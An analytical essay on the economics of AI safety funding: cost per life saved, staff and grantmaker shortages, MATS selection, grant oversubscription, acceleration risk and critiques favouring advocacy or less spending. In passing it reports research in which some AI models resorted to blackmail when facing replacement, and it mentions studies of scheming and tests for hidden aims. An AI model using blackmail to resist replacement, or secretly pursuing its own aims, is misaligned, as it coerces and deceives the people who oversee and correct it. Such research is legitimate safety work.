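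The cost of saving a life rises as funding grows. With Jones's elasticity of 0.01 and a 1 percent risk, it is now $1,600 to $2,300, but with a budget of $9 million it would be about $11. AI safety is still more cost-effective than the malaria charities, which save a life for $5,000, but only by a factor of two or three, and the advantage would disappear at about $4.1 billion a year. (At a 10 percent risk, that point would be $41 billion.) Safety funding could reach $4.1 billion soon. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. Adding 2 to 8 percent of that to today's safety funding would be enough.

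All of this assumes that k is constant, but it has surely risen. Research fellows at Anthropic studied how models from several companies behave when they face replacement or conflicting goals, and found that some resorted to blackmail. Nobody could have run that experiment in 2017 at any price, because the models didn't exist. But k would have to be at least 144 times as high to offset the growth in spending from $9 million, and nobody has measured k.

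The growth has also been uneven. A September 2025 count of staff at safety organizations lists about 620 people doing technical work. Only eight of them, in three small groups, worked on agent foundations, and four more did theory at the Alignment Research Center. MIRI's team of about ten dropped out of the count in 2024. The neglectedness argument for this kind of foundational research may be nearly as strong as it was in 2017, provided there are researchers to hire.

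### How fast the field can add people

The same count puts the whole field at about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. Its compiler estimated 400 for 2022. The number of technical staff has grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010.

The totals are rough. The count covers only organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many university researchers and most Chinese groups. It lists 10 technical staff at one Berkeley centre, but a member of the centre said there were about 18. It also overcounts in places, listing 25 people at a Cambridge institute where a staff member thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant.

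If the trend continues, the field will have about 1,400 people in 2026. Outside funding would then be $930,000 to $1.3 million per person, up from $440,000 to $515,000 in 2025. The full cost of a researcher is about $450,000, so funding per person was close to that cost in 2025 and would be two to three times that cost in 2026. Multi-year grants and computing bills explain some of the difference, and the count may be missing many people. Even so, funding is growing much faster than staff.

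The field has plenty of beginners. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about ten weeks, accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers (MATS 2026). Across all the field's research fellowships, 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to graduate in 2026, which is more than the estimated number of people working in the field.

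Many of the rejected applicants might have done well, since MATS can't predict performance accurately. In three cohorts, information from the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a timed coding test helped to predict who got in but not how well they did afterwards. But these results cover only people MATS admitted, and a test that doesn't help rank the best applicants can still be good at screening out the worst.

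It is unclear whether tougher selection has produced better fellows. *The bar at MATS* reports that mentors' ratings of fellows have risen consistently, but in MATS's own later analysis the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts. Both reports can be right if the rise came before those cohorts. Mentors may also expect more each year, which would hide an improvement.

Expanding the programme would be cheap. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) lists a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month for each fellow, or about $30,000 over ten weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. Doubling a cohort of 120 would add $3.6 million in stipends and computing, less than 0.3 percent of the year's outside funding. It would also require about 100 more mentors. Plenty of people offer to mentor, but MATS accepted only 27 percent of them for winter 2026, so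 it would probably have to lower its standard to find that many.

The harder shortage after the fellowship is of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Organizations have too few of them, so they hire the few people who can already work alone. If a newcomer needs four years to become a supervisor and each supervisor trains one person at a time, the number of supervisors doubles every four years, which is 19 percent growth a year. With two trainees each, it grows by 32 percent a year. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a field whose budget triples in a year can't triple its experienced staff that quickly.

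Higher pay at AI companies makes it harder for outside groups to keep the people they train. The average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. More than 40 percent of the first group of Anthropic's safety fellows later joined the company, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an unofficial copy of its announcement. A researcher who joins a company may still do useful safety work, so the field doesn't necessarily lose. But if nonprofits raise pay by 50 percent to compete for the same people, the same research costs donors 50 percent more.

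Researchers also move to companies to get access to the best models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art systems. But some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

### The shortage of people to give money away

Funders say a shortage of staff is what limits them in 2026. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, so each has to place between $22 million and $62 million this year. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer person, he wrote, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

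Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals so that its staff could look for founders instead. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, such as policy advice in neglected countries. A member of Coefficient's technical team reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that they spend most of the working day trying to get better proposals, for example by pitching research ideas to promising scientists. This takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among submitted applications.

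The limit on how much a funder can spend can rise a lot within a few years. *New roles on my team*, a hiring post from about 2023, put the previous year's grants from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team at about $25 million and predicted that more staff could double the amount. In 2025 the team made over $150 million in grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. This sixfold growth doesn't show that the later grants were as good as the earlier ones.

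Scott Alexander, who sometimes helps to choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), was puzzled that a shortage of grantmakers could hold money back. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, among them METR and MATS. Muehlhauser replied with reasons why a good group might still be short of money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and other funders' money is scarcer.
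- It would do some good with the extra money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- Coefficient funded it recently and can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue.

Diminishing returns explain a group's funding gap only when the group falls short of Coefficient's standard. The queue and the delay between reviews come from the staff shortage, and a group that wants independence from Coefficient can't solve its problem with Coefficient's money. The value of an additional dollar therefore depends on who gives it. A dollar given to Coefficient may go unspent for a year, while a donor who already knows one of these groups well can fund it next month.

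Muehlhauser's post is a job advertisement, and 80,000 Hours, which makes the same case, gets most of its money from Coefficient. Muehlhauser and 80,000 Hours therefore both have reason to stress how badly the field needs grantmakers. Closing a call for proposals is better evidence of that need, because it meant giving up further proposals.

Other funders try to spread the work of evaluating grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its main 2026 track has six recommenders for $10 million to $20 million. *Lightcone Commons* pays its evaluators 2 percent of what they recommend, or about $400,000 for its $20 million first round. The fee attracts people who wouldn't take a full-time job, but it also rewards them for recommending more. The Long-Term Future Fund makes 100 to 200 grants a year with the equivalent of about one full-time worker. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the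 fund is changing its leadership and has posted no grant updates since early 2024.

### How to read an oversubscribed grant call

Grant calls attract far more requests than they can pay for. A 2023 round called Lightspeed Grants received about 600 requests for a total of $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant got the most they asked for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the final grants at $9.62 million, so applicants asked for more than 15 times what they got.

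Most of that demand was for work that a careful funder wouldn't support. One evaluator found $15 million to $20 million of requests that met the usual standard and guessed that, with more time, they would have found another $5 million to $10 million. On that estimate, good projects needed two to three times the available money, rather than the 16 times requested. About $10 million to $20 million more would have been well spent in 2023, but the next $100 million would have gone to projects that the evaluator considered too weak.

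The more recent figures also need careful interpretation. According to 80,000 Hours, a single call for proposals can bring a grantmaker 500 projects. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants in Alexander's programme, which covers many subjects besides AI. He turned down some good ideas for lack of money and others because he couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, so a larger budget would have helped only the first group.

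In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), a recommender for SFF's 2026 round reports having more money to give and "much better funding opportunities" than before. This is one person's impression, but it is some evidence that the supply of good projects has grown along with the budget, as it would if k were rising.

### What the money has bought

Funders can name successes, and some were inexpensive. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs it, says in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient paid them to start a new organization, and she thinks it would have lost them if it had decided more slowly. 80,000 Hours also credits donors with supporting METR's chart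 of the length of tasks that AI can complete and a campaign that stopped a ban on state AI laws.

These examples come from people who raise money or recruit for the field, and who don't advertise grants that achieved nothing. MATS warns that the 123 replies to its survey of former fellows lean towards the successful ones. Grants can also get credit for results they didn't produce. For example, Founders Pledge gave the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has adopted the coalition's format for comparing test results, but since the grant pays for the dashboard, that decision isn't a result of it.

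Some grants look bad in hindsight. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post cites the early grant to OpenAI, which has since become one of the companies racing to build advanced AI. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash, and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

No funder has published a figure for safety gained per dollar. Coefficient wants its health grants to do at least 2,000 times as much good as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It doesn't use that test for AI safety, where grantmakers rely mostly on judgement and conversations with colleagues.

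A search of a large preprint server for safety terms returns 351 papers from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. Dividing the outside funding for 2025 by that year's papers gives about $125,000 to $150,000 per paper, not far from the $100,000 in the old LessWrong model. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because companies and universities paid for many of the papers and much of the outside funding went to things other than papers.

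The number of papers doesn't even track grant money. Interpretability papers rose from 69 to 657 a year over the same period, although one compilation of public grants lists only about $1 million given specifically for that subject. Companies and general grants to research groups must have paid for most of the growth. Interpretability would look like a bargain to a donor who considered only papers per grant dollar, mostly because that figure leaves out this other funding.

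A method that companies use is better evidence than a paper. Training from human feedback grew partly out of safety research that Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others published in 2017, and it is now a standard part of making a chatbot. It is probably the most widely used result of AI safety research. People who think such research can backfire also cite it as their main example.

### When safety research speeds up AI

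Training on human feedback made language models more useful to customers as well as easier to control. Critics conclude that safety researchers helped start the commercial race they now warn about. The researchers' defenders reply that companies had good reason to develop the method anyway, and that models would be harder to control without it. Nobody knows how much later companies would have developed it without the safety researchers, so the dispute remains unresolved.

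A small calculation shows how little acceleration it takes to cancel a project's benefit. Assume that all safety work is equally useful and that it has to be done before dangerous AI arrives. If ten people work for a year, they add ten years of work. If their results also bring dangerous AI forward by a month, the field's 1,400 people lose a month each, or about 117 years of work. The project breaks even if it speeds up AI by

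10 ÷ 1,400 of a year ≈ 2.6 days

Most projects probably have no such effect, since a team of ten would need a lot of influence to move the whole industry forward by days. But a new training method that every company adopts could do it. A test for hidden aims in AI models gives companies much less to sell, and theory with no immediate use gives them less still. The objection is therefore more a reason to choose topics carefully than to spend less overall.

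### Less money, for different work

*Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* argues for an initial budget in the low millions. Its author thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build a dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the next decade, and considers the evidence to the contrary thin, mostly philosophical arguments, opinions and intuitions about recent progress. The author would fund academics to ask from scratch whether AGI is coming, what technology it would use and whether it would be dangerous, and would increase funding if they found evidence of danger.

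The essay mainly argues that early safety work is limited by how little people know about the future technology. People in the 1890s who feared that powerful bombs might one day go off by accident could have done almost nothing about it, because they didn't know how the bombs would work. By the 1940s, scientists could do perhaps millions of times more. If AGI is decades away and will use methods that nobody has invented, spending money on its safety today is like spending money on bomb safety in the 1890s. Hanson makes a similar case for waiting.

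The comparison depends on whether today's systems resemble the dangerous ones. If they do, the right date is closer to 1940, and by the essay's reasoning the money is now worth millions of times more. Someone who gives this even a 10 percent chance should want far more than a few million dollars spent, because almost all of the expected benefit comes from that case. A defender of the essay would reply that the 10 percent guess is itself one of the intuitions the essay criticizes.

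Its other examples also suggest that larger sums are needed. The author praises NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids, as the right kind of project because it gathers information first. But finding out whether a danger is real can be expensive. NASA has budgeted about $1.2 billion for the telescope, roughly as much as outside funders expect to commit to AI safety in 2026.

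The essay shares some ground with current safety work, much of which already consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour. It objects partly to who does the testing, and calls for credentialed researchers who haven't made up their minds, peer review, and room for people who think the risk is imaginary.

### A closed circle

Transformer, which covers AI and itself gets most of its money from Coefficient, doesn't doubt that the danger is real but makes a related complaint that many safety researchers share funders, offices, friends and partners, and publish on their own forums. It describes a paper in which academics compare research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, to the studies of language in apes 50 years ago. Some of those researchers wanted so badly for the apes to talk that they read too much into what they saw, and the academics fear that worried safety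 researchers will make the same mistake.

The argument for publishing without peer review, and for hiring or funding people you already know, is that it is faster. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science also works badly, as some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

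Research groups in a closed circle share the same mistakes. If 50 of them rely on one wrong assumption, a donor adds very little by funding a fifty-first that relies on it too, however many good applicants there are. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover methods already known in language processing, and money spent on rediscovering them is wasted. Paying outside experts to review the main results would cost little compared with the grants, and only the results that most need checking would take weeks to review.

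### Laws and a slower pace

Other critics accept the danger but would spend additional money on politics. Some argue that researchers have already produced plenty of good policy ideas, but that almost nobody is turning them into draft laws and persuading legislators to pass them. They blame the funders, whose staff include about four academically minded people for every political advocate. American tax law adds to the problem, since ordinary charities can do only limited lobbying, and donors get no tax deduction for gifts to the nonprofits that can lobby freely.

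The staff count supports part of this. Organizations classed as advocacy groups had about 79 workers in 2025, compared with 620 in technical research. If both fields followed the logarithmic curve with the same k and the same cost per worker, the next dollar would do nearly eight times as much good in advocacy. But there is no reason to expect the same k, because a law can change what every company does and a failed campaign can turn a political party against AI safety altogether.

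One grantmaker who works on AI policy doubts that experience in advocacy teaches people what works, because results take years and even advocates disagree about which of their actions helped. Laws also depend on technical work, since a legislature can't usefully require companies to test their AI models for hidden aims until a working test exists.

Slower development and more research can also complement each other. A ten-year delay would give the eight people who work on agent foundations 80 more person-years of work. If donors first found and trained 80 such people, the same delay would provide 800 person-years.
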